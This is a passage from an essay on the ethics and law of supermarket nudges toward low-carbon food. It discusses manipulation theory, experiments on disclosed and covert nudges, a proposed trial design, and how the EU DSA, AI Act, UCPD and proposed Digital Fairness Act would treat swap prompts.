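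The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't justify every nudge, although the usual defence of nudging is that something has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, so Jones takes the opportunity to shove a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The inevitability of some bumping clearly doesn't excuse him. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine also rejects the argument that we might as well nudge because influence is unavoidable, although its author used to find such arguments convincing.

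The subway example is a weaker objection to the supermarket ranking products by carbon than it first seems, because the other passengers bump into people by accident, whereas the existing order of products is usually a deliberate push towards higher sales. Ranking by carbon can't be worse than that order just because it is deliberate.

The supermarket should still tell shoppers how it orders its products. It could add the label "Sorted by carbon footprint" and a menu for changing the order. Shoppers could then take the order into account, and those who wanted beef could find it quickly. The delivery-app experiment didn't explain its ranking to users, so it can't show how much of the effect would remain if they were told.

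### What scale adds

A single nudge towards eating lentils seems too small to wrong anyone very much. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue that critics should look at the whole structure of influence, not just single interactions. They think the real question is whether anyone has the legitimate authority to exercise that much power.

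Suppose a supermarket with a million customers gets one in a hundred to switch from beef to plant mince. It has changed what 10,000 people eat, but none of them can tell whether they would have switched anyway, so nobody is in a good position to complain. A friend who keeps recommending lentils affects far fewer people, and those people can argue back.

Susser and colleagues argue that software makes manipulation more worrying because it can adapt to each person's weaknesses and because people stop noticing interfaces they use every day. They mainly fear that manipulation will become a normal part of life, but they also see a threat to democracy, which relies on people making their own decisions.

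*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, objects that researchers need to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further, arguing that autonomy has little to do with what is wrong with manipulation, since the target still makes a choice. But the argument from scale doesn't depend on any individual losing much autonomy. Even if every shopper still chooses freely, whoever sets λ, the weight given to carbon in the ranking, has a lot of influence over what the country eats.

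Supermarkets had much of this power before they had websites, because shelf layouts also influence millions of people. But everyone in a shop sees the same shelves, and a journalist can photograph them. When a website shows each customer a different page, only the company can see the overall pattern. This is a good argument for letting outsiders audit the rankings, and it applies equally to a supermarket that promotes beef.

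### Does a good cause excuse manipulation?

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Many would say manipulation is wrong "pro tanto", meaning there is always a moral reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. On this view, the interrogator should still use an honest method if one would work.

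The supermarket has a much weaker excuse than the interrogator because each swap saves little. Many swaps together would save far more, but each one requires manipulating a shopper, so the wrong grows with the benefit.

The supermarket also has honest alternatives to manipulation. It could explain why a green attribute matters, which worked in the coffee and hotel experiment. If that isn't enough, it could cut the price of plant mince. It may prefer manipulation because a price cut costs money, but that is a weak moral defence.

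Susser and colleagues argue that even well-meant manipulation is harmful because it damages the process of deciding. They imagine someone who has struggled with a bad habit all their life and one day finds it gone. The person would be happy but might also be confused and suspicious. A shopper who noticed that they hadn't bought beef for a year, and didn't know why, might feel the same. People often change their habits without knowing why, so it is debatable how bad this is.

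*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two general reasons why manipulation is wrong. It fails to respect people's autonomy, and it replaces their choices with those of outsiders, who usually know less about their lives. The second reason is weaker against prosocial nudges. Shoppers know better than the supermarket what they would enjoy for dinner, but they don't necessarily know more about the emissions from cattle. The first reason is just as strong, because tricking people for the sake of the climate is no more respectful than tricking them for their own good.

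Manipulation is easiest to excuse when it helps people do what they have already decided to do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. This supports her decision, although an honest method would have been better. A shopper who has switched on a "less meat" filter is in a similar but much milder situation. Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*, similarly conclude that dark patterns are not always wrong and recommend judging them case by case.

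### Who gets to choose the cause?

Thaler and Sunstein defended nudges as a way to make people better off "as judged by themselves". That defence covers nudging a shopper who wants to eat less saturated fat, but it doesn't cover a supermarket nudging shoppers towards lentils for the sake of the climate when they are happy with beef. Prosocial nudges need a different justification, even when they are completely honest.

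The most obvious candidate for justifying a nudge is preventing harm to others. Liberals since John Stuart Mill have accepted that this can justify restricting people's freedom by law, so a prompt that anyone can close should be easy to defend. However, noticing a harm doesn't entitle someone to use any means to prevent it. Someone who thinks their neighbour drives too much can say so, but can't hide the car keys. The supermarket must also decide which harms matter most when they conflict, as emissions and animal deaths do with chicken.

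The second argument is about fairness. Eating less beef is a public-goods problem, and a nudge could help everyone do their share, but nudges don't spread the effort fairly. Hurried or guilt-prone shoppers may do most of it, while committed beef eaters eat as much beef as before. A tax on beef would at least apply to everyone who buys it.

The supermarket could also claim a democratic mandate, but the claim is convincing only if the law asks it to steer its customers. If the legislature has set a target for cutting emissions, promoting lentils helps to meet it, but the target doesn't settle whether people should eat less beef or fly less. The legislature could have taxed beef or required shops to list low-carbon food first, and it may have had good reasons not to.

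None of these arguments explains why a private company should choose the cause. The current managers may care about the climate, but a new owner could use the same software to promote a religious diet or the products of a favoured country. The supermarket already steers people for profit with no better authority, but shoppers expect a shop to want their money and can allow for it. They don't expect it to pursue a moral cause through its search results. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between two people, and something similar could apply to a shop and its customers.

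How much authority the supermarket needs should depend on its methods. Anyone can argue openly for a cause, so a true carbon label needs no special authority. Reordering products without telling shoppers needs much more authority than a supermarket has on its own. The supermarket could largely avoid the problem by letting shoppers choose the cause from a menu. Someone who selects "lower carbon" has made cutting emissions one of their own goals, so a nudge towards lentils makes them better off as judged by themselves.

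## What users think of being steered

Most shoppers will never choose a cause from a menu, so a supermarket needs another way to find out whether they endorse its nudges. Counting accepted swaps isn't enough. A shopper may accept a swap to lentils because they like the idea, didn't read the prompt or were in a hurry, and only the first reason suggests that the nudge left them better off in their own judgment.

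### Six measures of endorsement

| Measure | What the supermarket could ask or check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the abstract | "Should shops suggest greener swaps?" | How people feel when a prompt interrupts their own shopping |
| Perceived manipulation after use | "Did the shop try to control your choice?" | Influence that people never noticed |
| Satisfaction | "Are you happy with what you bought?" | Whether they would have been happier with the beef |
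| Intention to return | "Will you shop here again?" | Annoyance among people who have nowhere else to shop |
| Reversal | Do they swap the beef back, or buy it next week? | People who regret the swap but don't bother to undo it |
| Approval after disclosure | "We chose this wording because it sells the most. Should we keep using it?" | People who don't understand the explanation |

People tend to approve of nudges in the abstract. In the 2026 trial, for example, 77% approved of climate swaps. Surveys also find that people prefer open nudges to hidden ones. But Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, points out that these surveys usually compare two different policies, such as enrolling people automatically as organ donors and telling them about the benefits of enrolling. People who prefer the information may dislike automatic enrolment itself, even when the government is open about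 it.

Asking people whether they were manipulated works only if they noticed the influence, and *Nudgeability* reports that many people don't spontaneously notice a nudge. A shopper who never realised that the supermarket had moved the lentils to the top will truthfully say that nobody manipulated them. Opinions can also differ from choices. People choosing coffee and hotels liked plain disclosure, but it barely changed what they picked.

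When people undo a nudge, that is strong evidence that they didn't want it. *The effects of default nudges on promoting approval of welfare cuts* cites a study of office workers at the OECD, who restored their preferred thermostat setting after a large cut in the default temperature. But people in a cold office have a constant reminder to act, and they can adjust a thermostat in a few seconds. A shopper steered from mince to lentils can't undo the choice after eating them, so the supermarket would have to check what the shopper buys the next time they want mince.

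### More unfamiliar books, slightly less satisfaction

An experiment in early 2022 used several of these measures at once. The researchers recruited 1,064 users of Livros & Citações, a Brazilian book-recommendation site, and asked them to choose their favourite genres in an app. Each person then saw 24 books, with every second one from a genre they hadn't chosen. For 520 people, each book from an unchosen genre carried a message such as "90% liked this book" or "Recommended by Stephen King". The other 544 saw no messages.

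The messages raised the share of unfamiliar genres in people's reading lists from about 30% to 36%. People who saw them also opened more book descriptions (1.58 each, compared with 1.21) and took longer to choose (331 seconds, compared with 252).

However, among the 762 people who completed a questionnaire afterwards, those who had seen the messages were slightly less satisfied with their choices and with the app, and less inclined to use it again or read the books they had picked. They also found it less clear why the app had recommended those books. They rated the recommendations as slightly less accurate, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.095). All the differences were under 5%, and average satisfaction stayed above four out of five.

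These losses are small, but a site that counted only the books people added would have missed them. The reading lists were about the same length in both groups, so the messages led to roughly a fifth more unfamiliar books per list. That gain would disappear if people used the app a sixth less often. The experiment measured only whether people intended to come back, so it can't show whether their use would fall that much.

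About 100 people in each group left written comments, and nobody mentioned the messages. The researchers describe their nudges as transparent and suggest that the extra time gave people more chance to reflect, but elsewhere they acknowledge that the messages may just have distracted people. One kind of message, such as "Favorited 36 times today", also used an invented number, and people who saw it couldn't tell that it was false.

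### Feeling manipulated

In *Do Nudges Matter?*, Dolgopolova, Li and Roosen surveyed 3,000 people, who first made a hypothetical choice from a fast-food ordering screen. A third saw healthier items marked "Healthy choice", a third saw them marked "Popular choice" and the rest saw no label. The researchers then explained what a recommender was, using Netflix and Amazon as examples, and told the people who had seen a label that it was a nudge.

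The researchers measured perceived manipulation by asking people to rate six statements from 1 to 5, including "I believe RS [recommender systems] is unfair." People who perceived more manipulation found recommenders less effective and thought recommenders made choosing harder, and these views were associated with lower acceptance. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in how effective, easy to use or acceptable they found recommenders. Dolgopolova and colleagues conclude that people worry about algorithms and private data but are fairly indifferent to nudges.

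The link with effectiveness may run in either direction, because someone who gets useless recommendations may start to suspect the company's motives. The indifference to nudges is not very surprising, because the questions were about recommenders in general, and one label on a fast-food menu is unlikely to change what people think of Netflix. The supermarket should therefore ask about the swap offer itself.

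People may also react differently when the nudge is meant to help someone else. Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, interviewed 30 American students about recommenders that try to treat providers fairly, for example by showing items the system usually overlooks. Very few had thought about fairness to providers before. After a short discussion, many said it mattered to them, and one compared the issue to the disadvantage new musicians face on Spotify.

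Some students nevertheless worried about manipulation. One called fairness-aware recommendation "manipulative in some sort of way" and wanted the company to explain the change and then show the whole list without highlighting anything. Several others wanted to choose between fairness and personalisation themselves. Most wanted to read about the company's fairness goals, whether in a short note or on a separate page.

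The researchers had just explained to the students why fairness to providers mattered, so the students may have sounded more supportive of it than they would be as customers. None of them had to accept a worse recommendation for a stranger's benefit. But the interviews suggest that people can support a prosocial aim and still object to a company pursuing it without telling them.

### Does a nudge still work once people know about it?

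If disclosing nudges stopped them from working, the supermarket would have to choose between honesty and lower emissions. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges such as defaults "typically work best in the dark". Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning* (2015) using hypothetical advance directives, which tell doctors what care someone wants if they become too ill to say.

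The form covered five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. For some people, the researchers had already ticked the answers that favoured comfort, and for others, those that favoured prolonging life. Some people learned about this before filling in the form. The rest learned afterwards and then filled in a blank form. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

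| When people chose | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 |
| After a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 |
| Again, on a blank form, after learning about the default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 |

The default still had an effect after the warning, though apparently a weaker one. With the warning, the gap was statistically significant for the average and for dialysis, but not for the other four treatments. The participants were mostly well-educated volunteers making an imaginary decision.

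People learned from the warning that others had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to treat theirs as advice. A supermarket's disclosure would give shoppers such a reason, because they would learn that the shop recommends lentils for the sake of the climate. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that a default would hold up even better if people knew that policymakers had chosen it as the best option.

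In most later experiments, disclosing a nudge did little to weaken its effect. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications. On average, people followed disclosed nudges slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. Two corrections for publication bias removed this difference, while another raised it to 0.40. The difference also disappeared when the analysis included only studies that had a group without any nudge. The safest reading is that disclosure has made little difference in the situations researchers have tested.

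The situations studied are narrow. About 88% of the results concern defaults, and only two of the behavioural results come from field experiments. In many of the experiments, the nudge encouraged people to answer extra survey questions for the researchers, who also decided whether to approve their work and pay them. This gave participants a reason to please the researchers that shoppers don't have with a supermarket, and, as Michaelsen notes, participants may take a disclosure in that setting as an instruction.

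In one of the few exceptions, disclosing a prosocial default reduced the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. Other donation experiments found no significant drop.

Many people also don't take in disclosures. According to Michaelsen, about half of participants or fewer in several studies could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. In another pair of experiments, about a third noticed a preselected option without any disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out. These experiments therefore show that announcing a nudge rarely weakens it, but they don't quite show that a nudge works on people who understand it.

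Explaining how a nudge works may make it more effective. The Center for Social Norms and Behavioral Dynamics at the University of Pennsylvania reports that transparency helped in 38% of 87 tests and made no difference in 60%. Explaining the mechanism was the only kind of disclosure that clearly made nudges more effective. This may not apply to emotional appeals, since a short lesson about the identifiable-victim effect halved donations to the girl in the Save the Children experiment.

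The trial most relevant to the supermarket tested carbon rankings. In *Testing the impact of overt and covert ordering interventions on sustainable consumption*, 1,842 people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland shopped for a meal in a simulated online supermarket. The Food Standards Agency's *Testing ordering interventions* reports that they chose a more sustainable product 59.5% of the time when products appeared in random order, 58.8% when the shop put low-carbon products first without telling them, and 59.6% when it told them it had done so.

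Disclosure did no harm in this trial, but the ranking hadn't worked even without it. The trial therefore can't show whether the 12% cut in the delivery-app experiment would still have occurred if users had been told about the nudge.

When a supermarket explains a nudge can affect its reputation. Michaelsen found some experiments in which telling people about a nudge beforehand didn't change their opinion of its designer, and others in which telling them afterwards lowered it. If the supermarket explains its swap offers at all, it should do so when it makes them.

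### Nudging people who said no

Keeping a default after learning about it doesn't prove that someone endorses it. Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, explained nudges to 1,518 UK citizens and asked whether they agreed to receive one; 29% refused. They then nudged everyone, including those who had refused, by offering participants up to £10 to divide between themselves and a charity, with a £2 donation as the default.

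People who had refused kept the default almost as often as those who had agreed (66% compared with 68%). The researchers then told people whether their wishes had been respected and let them change the amount. Only 7% of those who had refused wanted to change it, about the same as the 6% among those who had agreed.

On scales from 0 to 10, people who had refused reported 1.3 points more resentment, 0.85 points less support for the nudge and about 1.55 points less happiness.

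The experiment doesn't fully support the title. People who refused were less trusting to begin with, and Gerver and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences but couldn't randomly assign people to refuse. Everyone who refused was nudged anyway, so the experiment couldn't show how they would have felt without the nudge. Some of their resentment may also have come from learning that the researchers had asked for their consent and then ignored their answer. Even so, a supermarket that measured only how many people kept the default would not have known that anyone was unhappy.

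Suppose the supermarket tests two versions of its swap prompt, each on 1,000 shoppers who have chosen beef mince. In one version, plant mince is already selected, and shoppers must untick a box to keep the beef. In the other, nothing is selected. A few weeks later, the supermarket explains how the prompt worked to those who accepted the swap and asks whether it should keep using the prompt. All the numbers are invented.

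| Per 1,000 shoppers | Plant mince preselected | Nothing preselected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the swap | 700 | 300 |
| Were satisfied with it | 560 | 270 |
| Wanted the prompt to continue, once they knew how it worked | 210 | 240 |
| Had no opinion | 290 | 45 |
| Objected | 200 | 15 |

Preselection adds 400 swaps, more than doubling the total, and 80% of the people who accepted are satisfied. But only 30% of them want it to continue, compared with 80% for the prompt without preselection, and fewer people in total want the preselected version to continue.

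The 290 people with no opinion are hard to classify. They haven't endorsed the prompt, but they don't mind it either, and their swaps help the climate as much as anyone else's. A supermarket that counts them as supporters will prefer preselection, while one that cares most about the 200 objectors won't. Either one should at least report the two groups separately, because a single approval figure would hide how it counted the people with no opinion.

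### Warnings and reasons against

The supermarket could also make its offers easier to endorse by including reasons to refuse them. Polleti, de Souza and Cozman (2020), in *Why should I not follow you?*, built a recommender that gives reasons for and against its suggestions. In an experiment, showing both significantly increased trust, engagement and persuasion. For the beef mince, such an offer might read "Plant mince: 9 kg less CO₂, but costs 50p more."

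This helps an honest supermarket, which may lose few swaps by being fair. But a dishonest one could use the same technique by admitting to a trivial drawback and leaving out the serious one. An increase in trust therefore doesn't show that people are better informed. A more useful test would be whether shoppers can say afterwards how the two products differ in price and carbon.

A similar idea is to describe the good and bad consequences of choosing an item rather than why the system picked it. This suits swap offers, because an explanation like "you often buy pasta" doesn't help a shopper see what they would gain or lose by switching.

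Warnings are another option, but they have drawbacks. Researchers recently tested them in an educational quiz where people used AI-generated information that could contain errors. In preliminary results, warnings tailored to the error improved people's accuracy, but they may also have caused confusion and reduced trust in the system. Some loss of trust is appropriate when a system makes mistakes. A supermarket could warn that its carbon figures are rough estimates when it compares two brands of plant mince, but the same warning on a suggestion to swap beef for lentils might needlessly discourage people.

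### A test of the swap offer

To find out what its own customers think, the supermarket could randomly divide those who buy beef mince into three groups.

- The control group gets no swap offers.
- The undisclosed group gets the offer with a neutral line, such as "Other products are available."
- The disclosed group gets the same offer with the line "We show this to people who buy beef, to cut carbon, in the wording that gets the most swaps. You can turn it off."

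The control group shows how many people would have switched anyway and how often they would have come back. The neutral line is included because any extra message can influence people. If 30% accept the undisclosed offer and 24% accept the disclosed one, a fifth of the supermarket's swaps depended on the lack of disclosure. The supermarket should compare everyone in each group, including people who never saw an offer or turned it off.

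Six weeks after the first offer, most customers will have cooked the substitute and bought mince again. The supermarket can then check how much beef they are buying, whether they have turned the offers off and how often they visit. It should also survey people who refused the swap, since they may have found the prompt the most annoying. The survey should ask about satisfaction and manipulation first, so that explaining the offer doesn't affect those answers. It should then explain the offer to everybody and ask whether the offer should continue.

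The supermarket should ask every group the same question about why it made the offer, but it shouldn't drop people who get the answer wrong. If more people get it wrong in one group than in another, dropping them would make the groups no longer comparable.

Many customers won't reply. Suppose 400 people accepted the swap, 200 of them answer the survey and 150 of those want the offer to continue. That is 75% of the replies, but the share of all 400 could be from 37.5%, if everyone who didn't reply objects or has no opinion, to 87.5%, if they all approve. Phoning a few of the people who didn't reply would narrow that range more than sending another thousand online surveys with the same response rate.

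The supermarket should report the results separately for people who might find the offer harder to resist or understand, such as older customers, people on low incomes and people who struggle with written English. It should do the same for people in a hurry, because Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, found that disclosure did not weaken a default on average but that its effects depended on how long people took to decide.

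Survey results from small groups are imprecise. If 20% of 100 respondents object, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and cutting it to 2 takes 1,600 respondents. The supermarket would therefore have to survey more people from these groups than their share of its customers. It should make sharing the information voluntary and keep it away from the software that chooses the offers. Otherwise, it will have built a list of the people who are easiest to pressure.

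Before the test starts, the supermarket should also decide what results would make it stop. It might withdraw an offer if, in any group, more than 10% of the people who accepted it object once they understand it, or if visits fall more than 2% below the control group's. Checking objections four times in each of five groups would give 20 chances to stop by mistake, so at the usual 5% significance threshold the supermarket could expect up to about one false alarm. That seems acceptable, since pausing a harmless offer would lose only a few weeks of swaps. Someone who gets no credit for the number of swaps should make the decision, because the offer that most needs stopping may also have the highest acceptance rate.

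## Laws against manipulative design

A supermarket could break the law through the design of its swap prompt even if most of its shoppers want the offer to continue. European law has especially detailed rules on such designs. Three acts already in force could apply to a swap offer, and on 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a fourth, the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which would replace one of them.

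| Law | Whom it binds | What a regulator must show | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 25 | Online platforms, except small companies | An interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to decide freely | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Businesses and public bodies that supply or use an AI system | A manipulative technique or an exploited vulnerability, distorted behaviour, and significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
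| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) | Any business that deals with consumers | Careless or dishonest conduct that distorts purchases, or a misleading, aggressive or blacklisted practice | Varies by country; the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries affected for coordinated cross-border cases |
| DFA (proposed), Article 10 | Any business with an online interface for consumers | An interface likely to deceive, manipulate or otherwise distort purchases, or a blacklisted design | 6% of worldwide turnover if the Commission brings the case |

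### Online platforms

In the DSA, an online platform is a service that stores and publishes other people's content, such as a social network or a marketplace with outside sellers like Amazon. A supermarket website of any size isn't a platform if it sells only the supermarket's own stock. Hosting customer reviews wouldn't necessarily make it one, because the definition excludes minor features that depend on another service.

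Even on a marketplace, Article 25 does not apply to practices "covered by" the UCPD or data protection law. The UCPD applies to almost everything a business does to sell to consumers, including swap offers. If "covered" means every practice the UCPD applies to, Article 25 would rarely apply to shopping. If it means only the practices the UCPD prohibits, Article 25 could still forbid a prompt that the UCPD allows.

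Recital 67, part of the DSA's introductory text, explains that Article 25 is meant to stop platforms from "deceiving or nudging" users. Taken literally, this would outlaw every ranked list, but recitals only guide interpretation, and Article 25 itself doesn't mention nudging. The recital also says that legitimate practices that comply with EU law, for example in advertising, are not in themselves dark patterns.

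The recital's examples are more useful to a designer. One is giving some options more prominence when asking for a decision, such as showing a bright green "Swap" button beside a faint grey "Keep beef". Another is repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made, for example with a weekly prompt. The distortion can be "on purpose or in effect", so a platform couldn't excuse a guilt appeal by saying that its software selected it automatically.

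The decisions so far offer little guidance on nudges of this kind. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for the site's blue checkmark. The checkmark had once meant that X had verified a user's identity, but X later sold it to anyone who paid. This part of the case concerned a deceptive symbol rather than pressure to choose something. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations were addictive, but that case relies on the DSA's duty to assess and reduce risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, notes that the Commission is looking at similar design questions at Snapchat.

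In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta had used a prohibited dark pattern on Facebook and Instagram. The apps let people choose a feed that didn't use profiling but later switched them back. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had sued, and the court ordered Meta to preserve people's choice. On the same reasoning, a marketplace that lets shoppers turn off sorting by carbon footprint shouldn't turn it back on at their next visit.

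### What the ranking rules leave out

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A marketplace that gave carbon a large weight would have to disclose this, but not the value of λ. If λ were only 0.05, the marketplace might not have to mention carbon.

Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A marketplace couldn't tailor its appeals to shoppers who chose this version, but it could still steer them by ranking low-carbon products such as lentils first, because a product's carbon footprint isn't personal data.

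Neither article applies to a supermarket that sells only its own stock. The UCPD's rule on explaining search rankings does not apply either, because it covers only sites where people search the products of several sellers. The UCPD's blacklist does require every business to disclose payments for a higher place in search results, so the supermarket must tell shoppers if the maker of the plant mince paid for it to come first. But no specific rule requires the supermarket to disclose that it put the plant mince first to help the climate, or because its own brand has the higher margin. This distinction is strange, since a hidden margin gives shoppers as much reason for suspicion as a hidden payment.

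### The AI Act's harm threshold

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, and it does bind supermarkets. A fixed formula for ranking products may be too simple to count as an AI system, but a language model or a loop that learns which appeals work would probably qualify. Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to show all of the following:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
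2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to them, to someone else or to a group.

"Subliminal" could mean only what people can't perceive, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to see. It could also include things they perceive without noticing the influence. People can see a list with lentils at the top, so reordering it without telling them could be subliminal only in the second sense. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 lean towards the wider meaning. They include misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another.

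The dispute matters less because Article 5(1)(a) also covers manipulative techniques that people can perceive. The guidelines recognize that a system can learn such techniques without anyone intending it, which could describe the loop that learned to use guilt. They also place transparent persuasion that respects people's autonomy outside the ban.

Most green swaps would fail the fourth condition whatever technique they used. In the earlier example, the plant mince costs 50p more than the beef. Someone tricked into buying it every week for a year would lose £26 and eat some dinners they didn't enjoy. They could go back to beef at any time. The criteria in the guidelines include how severe, lasting and reversible a harm is, and this harm is minor, temporary and fully reversible.

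There could be exceptions. A guilt appeal about food could seriously harm someone with an eating disorder, and soya mince could be dangerous to someone with a soya allergy who didn't read the label. The ban doesn't require intent to harm, so good motives wouldn't help the supermarket.

It is less clear whether many small losses can together count as significant harm. A loss of 50p a week would be hard to call significant for any one shopper, but if 100,000 shoppers each lost that much, the total would be £2.6 million a year. The article mentions harm to groups, and the guidelines list scale as a factor, so a regulator could at least try to argue that the combined loss counts.

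Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The same requirements of distortion and significant harm apply. The list doesn't include being tired or easily made to feel guilty, so a system that sent guilt appeals only to the people most likely to give in would probably be legal under this provision.

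### The general law on unfair selling

The UCPD has no such threshold, so it is the law that currently matters most to an EU supermarket. Its blacklist bans some practices in all circumstances. Other practices are unlawful if they are misleading or aggressive and likely to change what the average consumer decides. A general clause covers the rest. It prohibits a practice that breaches "professional diligence", roughly the care and honesty that consumers can reasonably expect from a business, and is likely to materially distort their economic behaviour.

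The directive defines distorting behaviour as appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't. A carbon label that persuades shoppers to buy lentils changes their behaviour without distorting it, however many it persuades, because it doesn't impair that ability.

This makes the research on nudges harder to use as evidence. In the delivery-app experiment, putting low-carbon dishes first cut the average footprint by 12%, which shows that people's decisions changed but not that they were less informed. A regulator could test for that by asking shoppers why they thought the plant mince came first. If most believed it was the best match for "mince" or the best value, the supermarket would have a much weaker defence. A "Sorted by carbon footprint" label would prevent most of this misunderstanding.

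EU law defines the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Compass Banca* that such a consumer's decisions can still be impaired by cognitive biases. But a regulator must show that the particular practice exploits a bias strongly enough to distort behaviour.

An invented norm message, like those the language model wrote in the coffee and hotel experiment, would be misleading if a real shop used it to sell a product. The law also bans aggressive practices, but these must involve harassment, coercion or "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. Persistence and exploiting a serious misfortune both count towards aggression. A supermarket has little power over someone who can close the prompt with one tap, so "Do you really want to be part of the problem?" is unlikely to count as aggressive.

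National authorities have used these rules against online pressure. In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games about €1.1 million, partly because its game *Fortnite* used phrases such as "Get it now" to push children to buy items. Children are easier to protect under the UCPD because a regulator can judge a practice by its foreseeable effect on a vulnerable group.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

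The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (DFA, 2026) would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) but keep most of its substance, including the general clause, the bans on misleading and aggressive practices, and the blacklist. These rules would become part of a regulation, which applies directly in every member state instead of through 27 national laws. The DFA would also add a chapter on digital fairness.

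Article 10 of the new chapter forbids online interfaces designed, organised or run in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA but applies to every business with an online interface. The rule would therefore cover our supermarket.

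Any breach of the new chapter would automatically count as unfair, so a regulator that had proved manipulation would no longer also need to prove a breach of professional diligence. The regulator would still need to know what counts as manipulation, and a court would face the same disagreements as the philosophers over whether the picture of the frightened calf is manipulative.

Article 10 also refers to a new blacklist of deceptive designs in Part III of the act's first annex. The Commission could add to this list later without new legislation, which may lead to arguments about how much lawmaking the Parliament and Council can delegate. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, but want it to cover the whole blacklist, since unfair practices also occur in physical shops. The DFA's title is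 misleading because its general rules also apply offline, although Article 10 would cover the order of products on a website but not on a shelf.

| Version of the swap | Under the UCPD | Under the DFA as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate offer, shown once | Legal | Legal |
| The same offer every week, despite refusals | Probably legal | At risk from the blacklist |
| Plant mince preselected in place of beef | Unlawful if shoppers don't realise what they are buying | The same, with a stronger case under Article 10 |
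| "Do you really want to be part of the problem?" | Probably legal | Depends on what counts as manipulation |
| Lentils ranked first without explanation | Probably legal | Probably legal unless shoppers misunderstand the order |

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists "repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions" among the blacklisted practices. This is the most surprising entry, because several swap trials used weekly offers, and a swap prompt by its nature asks people to reverse a decision. One prompt is hardly a repeated attempt, but the Israeli site's prompt, which kept coming back for four months, might be. Koutoukidis and colleagues dropped a swap after one refusal, which now looks safer.

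Preselection is harder to classify. Stanciuc mentions pre-ticked add-ons as another blacklisted practice, but a preselected substitute replaces the beef instead of adding to the bill. Shoppers might mind that more, since they would end up without what they came for.

### Is shaming on the list?

Since 2005, the EU's blacklist has barred traders from telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. The DFA would keep this rule, so a small grocer still couldn't write "If you don't buy our lentils, we'll have to close." The rule covers only this narrow kind of emotional pressure, and nothing in the old list forbids making shoppers feel guilty about animals or the climate.

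Several groups wanted the new list to go further. According to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*, the European Parliament asked the Commission in November 2025 to consider blacklisting emotional or ambiguous wording, undue prominence, pre-ticked choices and fake social proof. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, asked for a ban on emotionally manipulative framing designed to pressure people or distort their decisions.

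The new list has ten entries. Domínguez de Olazábal and Stanciuc between them name about six, including fake notifications, false claims of low stock, complicated ways to refuse and nagging pop-ups. Shaming is not among those they name, but it may still be banned, because Article 10's general ban also applies to designs that aren't on the list.

A blanket ban on emotional wording would probably be a mistake, because it could prohibit an honest description of a slaughterhouse as easily as a taunt. EDRi's version is better because it bans emotional framing only when it pressures people or distorts their decision. But a regulator would then have to prove the pressure or distortion, and a blacklist is supposed to make such proof unnecessary. The Parliament's request on undue prominence has a similar problem, since every list makes something prominent.

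### Vulnerable shoppers and personal data

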